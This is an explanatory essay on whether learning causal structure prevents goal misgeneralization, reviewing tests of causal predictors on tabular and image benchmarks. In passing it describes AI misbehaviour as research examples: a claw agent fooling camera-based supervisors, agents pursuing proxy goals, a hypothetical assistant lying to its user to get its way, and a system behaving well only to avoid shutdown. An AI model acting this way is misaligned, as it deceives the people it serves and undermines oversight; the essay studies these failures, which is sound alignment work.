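# What Tests of Causal Predictors Imply for Preventing Goal Misgeneralization

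## Causal features, distribution shift and goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system, in a situation unlike those it was trained on, keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers never intended. One proposed remedy is to get the system to learn the causal structure of its task, which means learning what brings about the outcome the designers care about and what merely tends to accompany it. The proposal borrows an old idea from statistics, that predictions based on causes should hold up better when circumstances change than predictions based on mere correlations.

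### A disease, its causes and its symptoms

A causal graph is a drawing of what influences what. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. A small medical example has three variables:

former smoking → diabetes → hypertension

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), draw a larger version of this graph, with more risk factors for diabetes and more of its consequences, such as heart disease. The arrows represent causal effects, not just correlations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains them through interventions. An intervention sets a variable's value by overriding its usual causes, while leaving every other process in the system unchanged. The arrow from smoking to diabetes means that changing whether people smoke can change whether they get diabetes, even with the other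 variables held fixed. No arrow runs from hypertension back to diabetes, so lowering blood pressure with a drug does not affect diabetes.

Suppose a clinic wants to predict who has diabetes. Smoking is a causal feature, an input that influences the thing being predicted. Hypertension is an anticausal feature, because it is an effect of diabetes. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) points out that machine learning often predicts causes from their effects. For example, when a person writes a 7, their intention to write it produces the image, so a program that reads handwritten digits infers a cause from its effect.

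A correlate is any input that predicts the outcome in training without causing it. Hypertension is one. Other correlates have no arrow to or from the outcome. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) repeats the well-known example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, perhaps because economic development affects both. If the data don't record economic development, it is an unobserved confounder, a common cause that the predictor cannot take into account.

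Confounders can also distort a causal link. Suppose poverty makes people more likely to smoke and, through their diet, more likely to get diabetes, but the data don't record who is poor. The measured link between smoking and diabetes then mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of poverty. In a region where poverty and smoking are less correlated, the measured link will be different, even though smoking raises the risk of diabetes just as much there.

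Some inputs both affect the target and are affected by it. Obesity, for example, raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin therapy can make patients gain weight. Nastl and Hardt put such inputs in a wider group that they label "arguably causal". An all-feature predictor uses every available input, whatever its causal role.

### What can change between domains

A domain is a setting from which data come, such as a region, a hospital or a school. A model learns from one or more training domains and then has to work in a new one. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 prediction tasks in which the training and test domains differ. One task is to predict who voted in a US presidential election, using different geographic regions for training and testing.

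Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The learning algorithm adjusts the model to minimize its average error on the training data. If blood pressure helps reduce that error, the trained model will rely on it, whatever its causal role.

Under covariate shift, the distribution P(X) of the inputs X changes. For example, the new region has more smokers. Under concept shift, the dependence of the outcome Y on the inputs, P(Y | X), changes, so the same smoking history and blood pressure go with a different chance of diabetes. The overall frequency of the outcome can also change, and Gardner and colleagues note that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of these changes.

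Researchers usually measure the damage from distribution shift by the shift gap, which is accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domain, both on held-out examples. The gap is usually negative. When Gardner and colleagues tested well-tuned standard models, it was about −4.5 percentage points for predicting diabetes across racial groups, and about −34 points for predicting whether pupils at unfamiliar schools would answer their next question correctly. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a model is good. A useless model that gives everyone the same answer has a gap of zero if the outcome is equally common in both domains.

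Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the standard measure of concept shift fails when one domain contains inputs that the other never produces, because P(Y | X) is undefined for an input that never occurs. They instead match inputs from the training domain with inputs from the new domain, keeping the total distance between matched inputs small, and compare the outcomes within each pair. This method gives a result even when the two sets of inputs do not overlap. But if the matched inputs are far apart, the result provides little evidence about whether the underlying relationship has changed.

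### Why a causal mechanism should stay fixed

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues give another simple example using weather stations. Altitude affects temperature. Austrian and Swiss stations stand at different altitudes, so the two countries' data differ overall, but the expected temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both because the same physics produces it. The expected altitude at a given temperature can differ between the countries because it depends on where each put its stations. The general principle is that a system consists of separate mechanisms, one for each variable given its causes, and that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged.

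Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) state this precisely in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*: the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same under any intervention on other variables in the system. This requires that the set of direct causes is complete, that nothing intervenes on the outcome itself, and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and its recorded causes. These conditions are easy to violate in practice.

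Invented numbers for the disease graph illustrate why the principle is useful. Suppose 30 percent of former smokers and 10 percent of everyone else have diabetes, and hypertension affects 60 percent of people with diabetes and 20 percent of people without it.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of former smokers | 10% | 50% |
| Diabetes among former smokers | 30% | 30% |
| Diabetes in the whole town | 12% | 20% |
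| Diabetes among people with hypertension | 29% | 43% |

Human biology is the same in both towns. A rule based on smoking that works in town A also works in town B, but a rule based on blood pressure alone becomes inaccurate, because the chance that someone with a symptom has the disease depends on how common the disease is.

The clinic can still use the blood pressure readings if it combines them with smoking history, because the combined predictor's estimates remain correct when it moves from A to B. By Bayes' rule, each estimate depends on the diabetes risk for a given smoking history and on how often diabetes causes hypertension, and both are the same in the two towns. A former smoker with hypertension has a 56 percent chance of diabetes in either town, which is a more informative estimate than the 30 percent from smoking history alone.

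This predictor will fail only if the effect of diabetes on hypertension changes. Imagine a town C, where doctors treat the blood pressure of diabetic patients so well that only 20 percent of them have hypertension, the same share as among people without diabetes. A blood pressure reading there carries no information about diabetes, so the former smoker's true probability of having it is 30 percent, but the predictor from town A still gives 56 percent. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a correlate can be completely reliable across one set of domains and fail in the next. Whether causal features predict better therefore depends on what changes in the new domain.

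Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues add that even when the mechanism stays fixed, a model learned from limited data can predict poorly on unfamiliar inputs, because it tends to fit best where the training inputs were dense.

### Capable systems with the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a system that acts in an environment, by strengthening whatever behaviour earns more reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin at the far end of every training level. "Get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earn the same reward throughout training, so the agent could learn either goal.

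Going to the end of the level is a proxy goal, which coincides with the intended goal in training but can differ from it later. Reaching the coin causes the reward, while reaching the end of the level is correlated with it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute the problem to how ERM ordinarily works. Two versions of a network can score equally well on the training data and behave differently on new data. Which version training produces depends on the algorithm's built-in biases and on chance, such as random initialization.

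Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning as a failure in which an agent collects little reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize something else. Shah and colleagues extend the idea to any learning system and also require that the system still be able to perform the intended task in the new situation. Under both definitions, the behaviour only has to amount to doing some other task well, and the system need not have an inner representation of a goal, let alone a desire.

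Goal misgeneralization is different from a failure of capability. One of Shah and colleagues' agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, which is goal misgeneralization. An agent acting at random would usually have scored about zero or slightly better, so here the agent's competence made the outcome worse.

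The two kinds of failure can also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of how much reward each outcome is worth. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement can make the goal failure worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. This possibility complicates any proposal to make agents safer by teaching them more about causes.

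A badly specified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to grasp a ball with a claw, with human supervisors judging its success from a camera image. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping, and the supervisors rewarded it by mistake. In the coin game, the reward is not at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that the agent receives it if and only if it collects the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also distinguishes the two problems, though a single system can have both.

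### Average accuracy and the cases where goals part

In all 16 of their prediction tasks, Nastl and Hardt found that predictors using all features were more accurate in new domains than predictors restricted to causal features. This is a problem for the causal proposal. If causal features do not help ordinary predictors in new domains, it is unclear why causal structure would keep an agent's goal intact.

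The two questions differ partly because researchers score a predictor on its average accuracy, whereas an agent's goal can be identified only in situations where the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions. Those situations may be a tiny part of any average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models the worrying case as a shift in how common they are, from almost none of the training levels to almost all of the deployment levels. Suppose that the coin is at the end of the level in all but one of a thousand training levels, and that every level offers the same reward. An agent that always runs to the end then loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, which is easy to miss in a training score. If the coin is somewhere else in every deployment level, the same agent collects it only by accident.

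Errors also have different consequences for predictors and agents. Using a correlate improves a predictor if it corrects more errors than it causes, since each wrong answer counts once and a mistake about one patient does not affect the prediction for the next. An agent's actions, however, help determine which situations it meets later, and Langosco and colleagues warn that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. A correlate that improves average accuracy could therefore be a poor basis for a goal. The claim that training on causal structure would give an agent a better goal needs separate evidence.

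## How learning causal structure is meant to prevent goal misgeneralization

The case for learning causal structure rests on four premises, and evidence against one may not count against the others. A hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues helps distinguish them. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, developers train an AI assistant to organise Alice's social life. Alice usually meets her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what Alice would like" lead to the same bookings throughout training. Once the pandemic begins, Alice prefers video calls, but the assistant keeps booking restaurants.

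### Four premises

The separation premise is that the wrong goal is a proxy, linked to the intended goal only by a correlation in the training data. The assistant fits this description, because Alice approves of a booking because it suits her, and restaurants happened to suit her before the pandemic. Some wrong goals may not fit. Shah and colleagues also imagine a system that behaves well in training only because its developers would otherwise shut it down. Such a system could have almost any goal. If its goal were unrelated to every feature of its training tasks, a causal method would have no correlate to find.

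Identification is the premise that training can reveal which goal is the intended one and which is the proxy. If Alice only meets people in restaurants, her bookings fit both goals equally well, and no learning method can choose between them from the bookings alone. Any training set leaves many such circumstances fixed. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a pandemic, the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water. A learner needs variation, experiments or prior assumptions to tell the goals apart. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) shows how much variation it may need. Its method, REx, trains a predictor to have the same error in every training domain. If all the relationships are linear, REx provably finds the true causes of an outcome when the domains include three different interventions on every input, which few people would let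 an assistant make in their social lives. The inputs must also include all the causes, and the outcome must be equally noisy whatever the inputs are.

The robustness premise is that a system relying on the intended causes does better under the shifts that matter. For an ordinary predictor, those are the shifts it will encounter in use, while for an agent's goal, they are the situations where the proxy and the intended goal require different actions, as they did for Alice's assistant during the pandemic.

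Finally, the pursuit premise is that a system that represents the intended structure will act on it. The assistant in the example may know all it needs to about Alice's new preference and still not act on it. In the dialogue that Shah and colleagues invent, Alice asks for a video call, and the assistant falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID so that she will agree to a restaurant. A better model of what Alice wants would only make this assistant more persuasive.

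### A causal model of human preferences

One detailed version of the proposal would apply causal representation learning to human preferences. Causal representation learning is a family of techniques that find high-level causal variables in low-level data such as pixels or text. An encoder network compresses each observation into a small number of variables, a causal model describes how those variables influence one another, and a decoder network reconstructs the observation from them. For Alice, the raw data might be messages and calendar entries, and the variables might include her health, the company and the place. The proposal would use causal models only for the part of the system that represents what people want, not as a general replacement for deep learning.

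The system would train on many unlabelled observations and a small amount of human feedback. It could also request demonstrations in situations designed to separate correlated features. For instance, it might ask Alice what she would want if a friend were ill. After deployment, it would still occasionally receive new data about people's preferences and adjust the model.

The three claimed advantages match three remedies that Shah and colleagues list for goal misgeneralization. They recommend more diverse training data, but warn that designers have trouble anticipating which kinds of diversity will matter. A learner with a causal model could look for situations in which its hypotheses disagree and ask about those. Shah and colleagues also recommend keeping every hypothesis that fits the data and deferring to humans when the hypotheses conflict, although a system that acts only when all its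 hypotheses agree may hardly ever act. A causal model has explicit variables for unknown influences, so the learner can represent its uncertainty.

Their remaining suggestion is to improve the learning algorithm's inductive (built-in) biases. A learner biased towards modelling causal mechanisms separately could keep most of its model in a new environment and relearn only the mechanism that had changed. If Alice's dislike of infection stayed the same and only the risk of infection rose, the assistant would need little new data to switch to video calls. This works only if the mechanisms it keeps have not changed.

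The proposal's author concedes several limits on identification. Causal models are hard to learn even when researchers already know which variables matter, and causal representation learning must also discover the variables. When the author made the proposal, this approach did not match the best standard methods on ordinary prediction tasks, and it may require too many resources to be practical. It cannot separate features that are perfectly correlated in the data, although a little new data in which they differ may be enough. The author also concedes that an agent that has learned human preferences will not necessarily optimise them, which leaves the pursuit premise without support, and that the research might improve AI systems' capabilities more than their safety.

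The suggested first step is therefore to test the techniques in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares. Everything in them is observable except the human's preferences, and bad ideas fail quickly. Researchers would also try to work out when preferences are impossible to identify, so that designers could take precautions.

### Why more data may not cure causal confusion

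Two machine learning researchers argued in 2022 that large AI models trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) on a huge fixed dataset develop causal confusion, meaning that they rely on a correlate instead of the actual cause. No dataset records everything that influences the outcomes in it, so a model cannot predict perfectly from the recorded causes alone, and ERM leads it to use correlates as well. This argument is a reason to think that ordinary training won't solve the problem by itself.

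When developers then use the trained model to act, its actions create situations that the dataset did not contain, where the correlates can fail. Confusion about how the world works leads to capability failures, while confusion about something in the goal can lead to goal misgeneralization. The two researchers thought causal confusion was more likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts than from becoming highly competent, which would make it worse for alignment than for capabilities.

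The researchers give a counterexample to the obvious answer of training on more varied data. In it, a person tends to wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun is out. The forum discussion *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* ("OOD" means out of distribution, and "x-risk" existential risk) gives the researchers' numbers. On days when the person wears shorts, they buy ice cream 90 percent of the time if it is sunny and 25 percent of the time if it isn't.

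Suppose people wear shorts on 80 percent of sunny days and 20 percent of overcast days, and that shorts have no effect on appetite for ice cream. The 90 and 25 percent figures then apply whether people wear shorts or trousers. The dataset records clothing and purchases but not the weather, so the sun is an unobserved confounder. Half the data come from a sunny town and half from a cloudy one.

| | Sunny town | Cloudy town | Both towns pooled |
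|---|---|---|---|
| Days with sun | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Sun on days with shorts | 94% | 50% | 80% |
| Ice cream on days with shorts | 86% | 58% | 77% |
| Ice cream on days without shorts | 58% | 29% | 38% |
| Ice cream on all days | 77% | 38% | 58% |

If *s* is the share of shorts days that are sunny, the chance of ice cream given shorts is

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 × *s* + 0.25 × (1 − *s*).

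In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, Prashant, Khatami and colleagues give the general form, P(Y | X) = E<sub>P(Z | X)</sub>[P(Y | X, Z)]. The prediction is an average over the values of the hidden confounder Z, weighted by how common each value is for the given input. The difference in weather between the two towns is therefore enough to produce concept shift, even though people behave the same way in both.

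A model trained by ERM on the pooled data estimates 77 percent for someone in shorts, which is 9 points too low in the sunny town and 19 points too high in the cloudy one. More records from the same towns will not change the estimate. If developers add eight more cloudy towns, it falls to 63 percent, which is better for cloudy towns but 23 points too low for the sunny one, even though the sunny town was in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* observes that ERM's solution depends on the mix of domains in the data. To make the estimate correct for a new town, developers would have to match the training data to that town's weather or tell the model which town each record comes from.

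Town labels would fix the forecasts but not the causal confusion. Suppose an ice cream seller in the cloudy town considers handing out free shorts. The pooled model gives a customer in shorts a 77 percent chance of buying, and with town labels it gives 58 percent. The true figure would stay at 38 percent after everyone put on shorts, because the giveaway would not change the weather. The model with town labels is still wrong because shorts are more common on sunny days even within one town, and the label does not show what the weather is on a given day.

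A seller with a correct causal model would know not to bother, but that model would predict less accurately than the pooled one. Because clothing has no effect, the causal model ignores it and estimates 58 percent every day. In either town, the average squared gap between its estimate and the true rate is about 0.056, compared with about 0.018 for the pooled model, which uses shorts. Choosing a model by predictive accuracy would therefore favor the causally confused one in both the old domain and the new one.

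Hidden confounding may also explain many of the results on real data. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the success of all-feature predictors to it. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with the input within every domain but falls with it in the pooled data, because a hidden confounder has a different average in each domain. A standard regression and several methods designed for unfamiliar domains learned the wrong direction. Giving the model summary statistics for each domain recovered the right direction, and adding an input that carried information about the confounder improved the predictions further. Such an input need not cause the outcome, so restricting a predictor to causal features can remove information that would have corrected for the confounder.

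### When variety does help

More diverse training data can prevent goal misgeneralization when the true cause is visible. In the coin game, the agent can see the coin, and Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevented the failure. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, larger differences between training domains can bring ERM close to a predictor that is stable across domains. The shorts example is harder because the data don't record the stable cause, and shorts go with ice cream in every town, so pooling the towns' data can't remove the correlation.

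Invariance methods use variety more deliberately, by looking for relationships that hold in all the training domains. The best-known, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same classifier is best in every domain. The two researchers doubted that such methods would fix causal confusion in large models, because developers would need to know which domain each piece of data came from, it was unclear whether the methods worked in practice, and even in principle they probably could not remove causal confusion in general.

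The experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* support the practical doubt. In one task, models classified handwritten digits as low or high. The digits' colour, red or green, was a strong clue in training but misleading in the test. REx reached 69 percent accuracy in the test domain, IRM 67 percent and ERM only 17 percent. But on a version of the task in DomainBed, a standard test suite, all three scored about 52 percent when settings were chosen using only the training domains. The paper also points out that a relationship can be stable across domains without being causal. Such a relationship may be fine for forecasting, but choosing an intervention requires a causal model.

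The two researchers reduced their disagreement with optimists to four cruxes. Three were whether the training data contain misleading correlations, whether large-scale ERM training picks them up, and whether a deployed model's actions will change its situation too suddenly for continued training to keep up. They expected the answer to all three to be largely yes. The fourth, which they considered most important and were least sure about, was whether fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, can correct the misleading correlations in a model's representations. Evidence on this question comes mostly from large pretrained models.

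### Could a large network find the cause by itself?

The critic in *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* objects that a neural network is not limited to the variables in its data. The critic argues that a deep network could learn that shorts, sunscreen and ice cream go together and form an internal variable for their common cause, just as Gregor Mendel discovered factors of inheritance that he could not observe. The researchers reply that Mendel needed the ability to intervene, and that a network trained on fixed data can hypothesise such a variable but cannot determine whether it is the right one, or what value it has, without domain labels or data from interventions.

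Their answer is too strong when the data contain good clues. If people who buy sunscreen almost always do so on sunny days, a model can infer the weather quite accurately from sunscreen purchases. *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders using Observed Concepts and Proxies* shows that, when all the data are discrete, the best predictor for a new domain can be determined from suitable clues of this kind in the original domain and unlabelled data from the new one. The problem can't be solved without some assumptions about the shift.

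Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, tested whether a network can identify the domain it is in. Before classifying an image, the network received other, unlabelled images from the same domain. On handwriting from unfamiliar writers, its accuracy rose from 79 percent without these extra images to 87 percent with 25 of them, while ERM scored 79 percent. Each training sequence contained images from a single writer. When the researchers mixed writers within the training sequences, accuracy with 25 images was only 81 percent. On rotated digits, the network trained on mixed sequences did worse than ERM. Mixing made almost no difference on the other two datasets, tumour scans and corrupted photographs.

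A network can sometimes infer a hidden difference between domains, but on some tasks it needs training data that keep each domain's examples together, which is a weak form of domain label. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) reports that a set of examples from the same environment improved predictions in a toy problem, and that an explicit environment label helped slightly more. Ordinary text already has some of this structure, since passages from the same context usually appear together in a document. However, Gupta and colleagues warn that a network that adapts to its context might rely on spurious correlations that predict well in that context.

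Another objection is based on compression. A model that predicts data well can also describe it briefly, and a long list of unrelated correlations is an inefficient description of a world with a few simple causes. On this view, models should drop the correlations and keep the causal structure as they improve. In a variant of the argument, a model would learn both and, much like people, remain unsure which correlations are real. The researchers had anticipated views of this kind. They allowed that a good causal model may eventually be the simplest way to explain the data, but called this speculative.

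In the shorts example, if the weather is missing from the data and nothing else reveals it, knowing about the shorts saves about 0.12 bits per record in describing who bought ice cream. Over a million records, that saves far more bits than it takes to write down the rule, so a model that compresses well will keep the correlation. If other parts of the data describe the weather on the same days, an explanation based on sunshine can compress the data better. The compression argument is therefore most plausible for very broad datasets, and it still requires the cause to leave enough traces in them.

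The remaining objection is specific to language models, whose training text is full of causal knowledge, from the moon's effect on the tides to the warning that correlation is not causation. People also learn most of their science from books rather than from their own experiments. A model that has absorbed this knowledge might reason correctly about its own actions, especially after further training through interaction. Others replied that children learn what causation is by dropping things and testing their parents' limits, which a model trained only on text cannot do.

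The researchers split this objection in two. They thought models would probably learn to imitate human discussion of causes, but doubted that the skill would be robust. They were more sceptical that the same knowledge would govern a model's internal reasoning. Language models have become far more capable since 2022, so the doubt about what they can say on causal questions is much weaker now. Whether a model uses that knowledge to choose its actions is a separate question, which belongs to the pursuit premise.

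When the critic suggested that causal confusion was mainly a problem of capability, the researchers conceded that a system with general or superhuman intelligence would, almost by definition, not be causally confused. But they claimed that scaling up training on fixed data might not produce such a system. If they are right, causal confusion is a danger mainly in systems that are capable but still misunderstand important parts of the world. If a system understood the world well and still had a wrong goal, the goal would need some other explanation, and teaching the system more about causes would not correct it.

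### Which premises tests of predictors can reach

Tests of causal predictors, such as Nastl and Hardt's tests on forecasting, bear most directly on the robustness premise. Even for robustness, as the shorts example shows, results about forecasting what people will do may not apply to choosing what to do to them.

The same tests provide only limited evidence about identification. Nastl and Hardt used their own judgment of what influences what to choose the causal features by hand, so their comparison does not show whether a learning algorithm could have found the same features. Tests of IRM and similar methods provide more evidence, because those methods have to find the stable relationships themselves. These tests provide almost no evidence about separation and pursuit, because a predictor of diabetes or voting has no goal that could turn out to be a proxy, and it takes no actions that would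 show whether it uses what it has learned.

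## Tests of causal predictors on real tabular and image data

Nastl and Hardt's comparison of feature sets is the most direct test of the robustness premise for ordinary predictors. They trained the same kinds of model on causal features alone and on all available features, then measured each model's accuracy in a domain absent from its training data.

### How the comparison worked

Each of the 16 tasks asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient will die in hospital. Fourteen tasks come from TableShift, the benchmark by Gardner and colleagues. The other two, on poverty and the use of health care, come from earlier research. Five of the tasks show how much the number of features varies:

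| Task | Domain kept for the test | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Different racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | The US South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Hospital mortality | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The datasets do not record which features are causes, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand after consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. For diabetes, the four features that met this standard were sex, education, former smoking and marital status. They included marital status because marital stress appears to raise the risk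 of diabetes.

The arguably causal set adds features like obesity, and others whose influence on diabetes is plausible but uncertain. It also includes diet, exercise and current smoking, since people who learn that they have diabetes have good reason to change these habits. The anticausal features are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attacks, strokes and having health insurance. Insurance is included because the cost of treating diabetes encourages people to get it.

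The strict rule leaves some causal sets very small. For income, the set contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. Education and occupation affect pay, but people also need money for college, and income from other sources can affect what work they choose, so Nastl and Hardt put education and occupation in the arguably causal set. Poor predictions of income from the four demographic features are weak evidence against causal features in general, so the arguably causal set provides a fairer comparison.

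The standard models were neural networks of several kinds and gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees and are a strong default for tabular data. Nastl and Hardt also tried methods designed for distribution shift. One of these, distributionally robust optimization, trains a model for the worst case among distributions close to the training data. Five others were invariance methods, including IRM and REx. These need at least two sizeable training domains, which only eight of the tasks have.

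Nastl and Hardt tried 50 settings for each method and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. Developers would have to choose in much the same way because they have no labelled data from the domain where the model will be used. Nastl and Hardt then compared only the models on each feature set's Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other model with the same features beat in both the training domains and the new one. The main comparison used 42,000 trained models, and further checks used another 468,000.

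### What happened in the 16 tasks

Models with all features were the most accurate in every task, within error bars, both in the training domains and in the new one. The error bars matter because some margins are tiny. For diabetes, the plotted accuracies in the new domain span only about one percentage point, even including a predictor that always gives the same answer, compared with about 20 points for income.

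In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features predicted the more common answer for essentially everyone. These results show that a few strictly chosen causes may not be enough to predict the outcome. They are weaker evidence about whether causal relationships hold in new places, because these models had hardly learned any relationship to test.

The arguably causal sets are less open to this complaint. They did better than the strict causal sets in all 16 tasks, up to error bars, but still did not beat all features. In 15 tasks, their shift gap was indistinguishable from the gap with all features, so adding the non-causal features did not make the models noticeably more fragile. The strict causal sets had a significantly larger gap than all features in seven tasks and a clearly smaller one only for hospital mortality, because there the causal models predicted the majority answer.

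Five tasks have features that Nastl and Hardt considered anticausal. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. The blood pressure readings in the invented towns followed the same pattern.

The invariance methods did not improve on standard models with arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could use them. Their accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the hand-picked causal sets in three tasks for IRM, four for REx and five for each of two newer methods. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have extracted roughly the same causal information as the experts, or may just predict poorly. If the methods did find the causes, that would support the identification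 premise but weaken the case for robustness, since finding them brought no benefit.

Causal discovery algorithms, which estimate the causal graph from the data, rarely identified any variables as causes of the outcome. Invariant causal prediction, the method that Peters and colleagues built on their stability principle, did so in one of six tasks. The classic PC algorithm did so in four of 14, and a relative of PC that allows for hidden confounders in one of 14. For unemployment, PC selected a person's occupation and the number of weeks they had worked in the past year, but weeks worked is much more plausibly an effect of unemployment than a cause.

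Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost none of these sets significantly beat the full set of features. The exception was in ASSISTments, the task about pupils at unfamiliar schools solving problems in an online learning tool.

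Every subset of features that did better on ASSISTments left out the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding. The skill clearly influences whether a pupil answers correctly, so in the one case where dropping a feature helped, the harmful feature was a cause. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this. Perhaps schools teach skills in a different order or to a different standard, so a skill that is easy for pupils at one school is hard for pupils at another, but nobody appears to have tested this.

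### The same pattern in earlier benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had found something similar for images. Their test suite, DomainBed, contained seven datasets, each with several domains. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained 45,900 neural networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods under identical conditions, hiding one domain at a time and training on the others. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

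Their version of ERM also beat the best earlier results they listed on four datasets. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning, more training data on one dataset, and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes that the gains researchers had reported before DomainBed came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

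IRM has a large advantage on the coloured digits, where colour is a misleading clue, but only if researchers choose its settings using labelled data from the test domain. The table gives average accuracy in percent for ERM, IRM and CORAL, a method that makes the statistics of a network's internal features similar across domains.

| Method | Coloured digits, tuned on training domains | Other six datasets, tuned on training domains | Coloured digits, tuned on test domain | Other six datasets, tuned on test domain |
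|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 69.5 | 58.5 | 70.7 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 68.4 | 70.2 | 69.0 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 69.8 | 57.6 | 71.0 |

On the other six datasets, IRM trails ERM even with this help. A distinction in *OoD Bench* (2022) may explain the difference. In datasets such as PACS, the new domain mostly contains a different kind of image, while in the coloured digits the correlation between a feature and the label changes. An invariance method should help when such a correlation changes, and IRM did help on the coloured digits once it had the right settings. A developer without labels from the new domain can't choose settings this way, so even here the robustness premise depends on identification.

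Later researchers have questioned DomainBed's procedure but have not overturned its main finding. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) objects to starting from networks pretrained on labelled images and to testing on only one domain at a time, and its new leaderboards correct for both. But *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes the evidence as showing that no method consistently outperforms ERM on DomainBed or WILDS, a suite of datasets with naturally occurring shifts.

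In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues extended the comparison to tables. They tested 19 methods, and none consistently outperformed the standard baselines. Some robustness methods had smaller shift gaps, but they were also less accurate in the training domain. Across all tasks and methods, accuracy in the training domain and the change in how common the outcome was together accounted for 99 percent of the variation in new-domain accuracy.

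In July 2026, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained to handle tables in general, on three TableShift datasets. All nine did worse in the new domain, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the kind of shift, and models that did better in the training domain still tended to do better in the new one. Distribution shift therefore remains a problem for these newer models, though the evaluation did not compare causal features with others.

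### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski and colleagues think Nastl and Hardt's result is less surprising than it looks. They examined the per-feature plots of concept shift in Nastl and Hardt's appendix for three tasks where using all features had the largest advantage: predicting income, voting, and whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. Many of the features with the largest concept shift were ones Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal. These included race and place of birth for income, and age and difficulties with memory or sight for public insurance. Many non-causal features showed little or no concept shift.

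This should not happen if a complete causal mechanism is the same everywhere. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or the data omit confounders that differ between domains. They argue that the all-feature models won because they had access to stable non-causal features, and that the experiment did not test causal theory because the theory's assumptions did not hold.

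The plots support the second half of that argument better than the first. If they measure the shift one feature at a time, a real cause can show concept shift without any mislabelling, just as the measured link between smoking and diabetes varied with how strongly smoking correlated with poverty. A large shift in a single feature shows that it isn't the whole mechanism, which was already likely since the causal set for income left out education.

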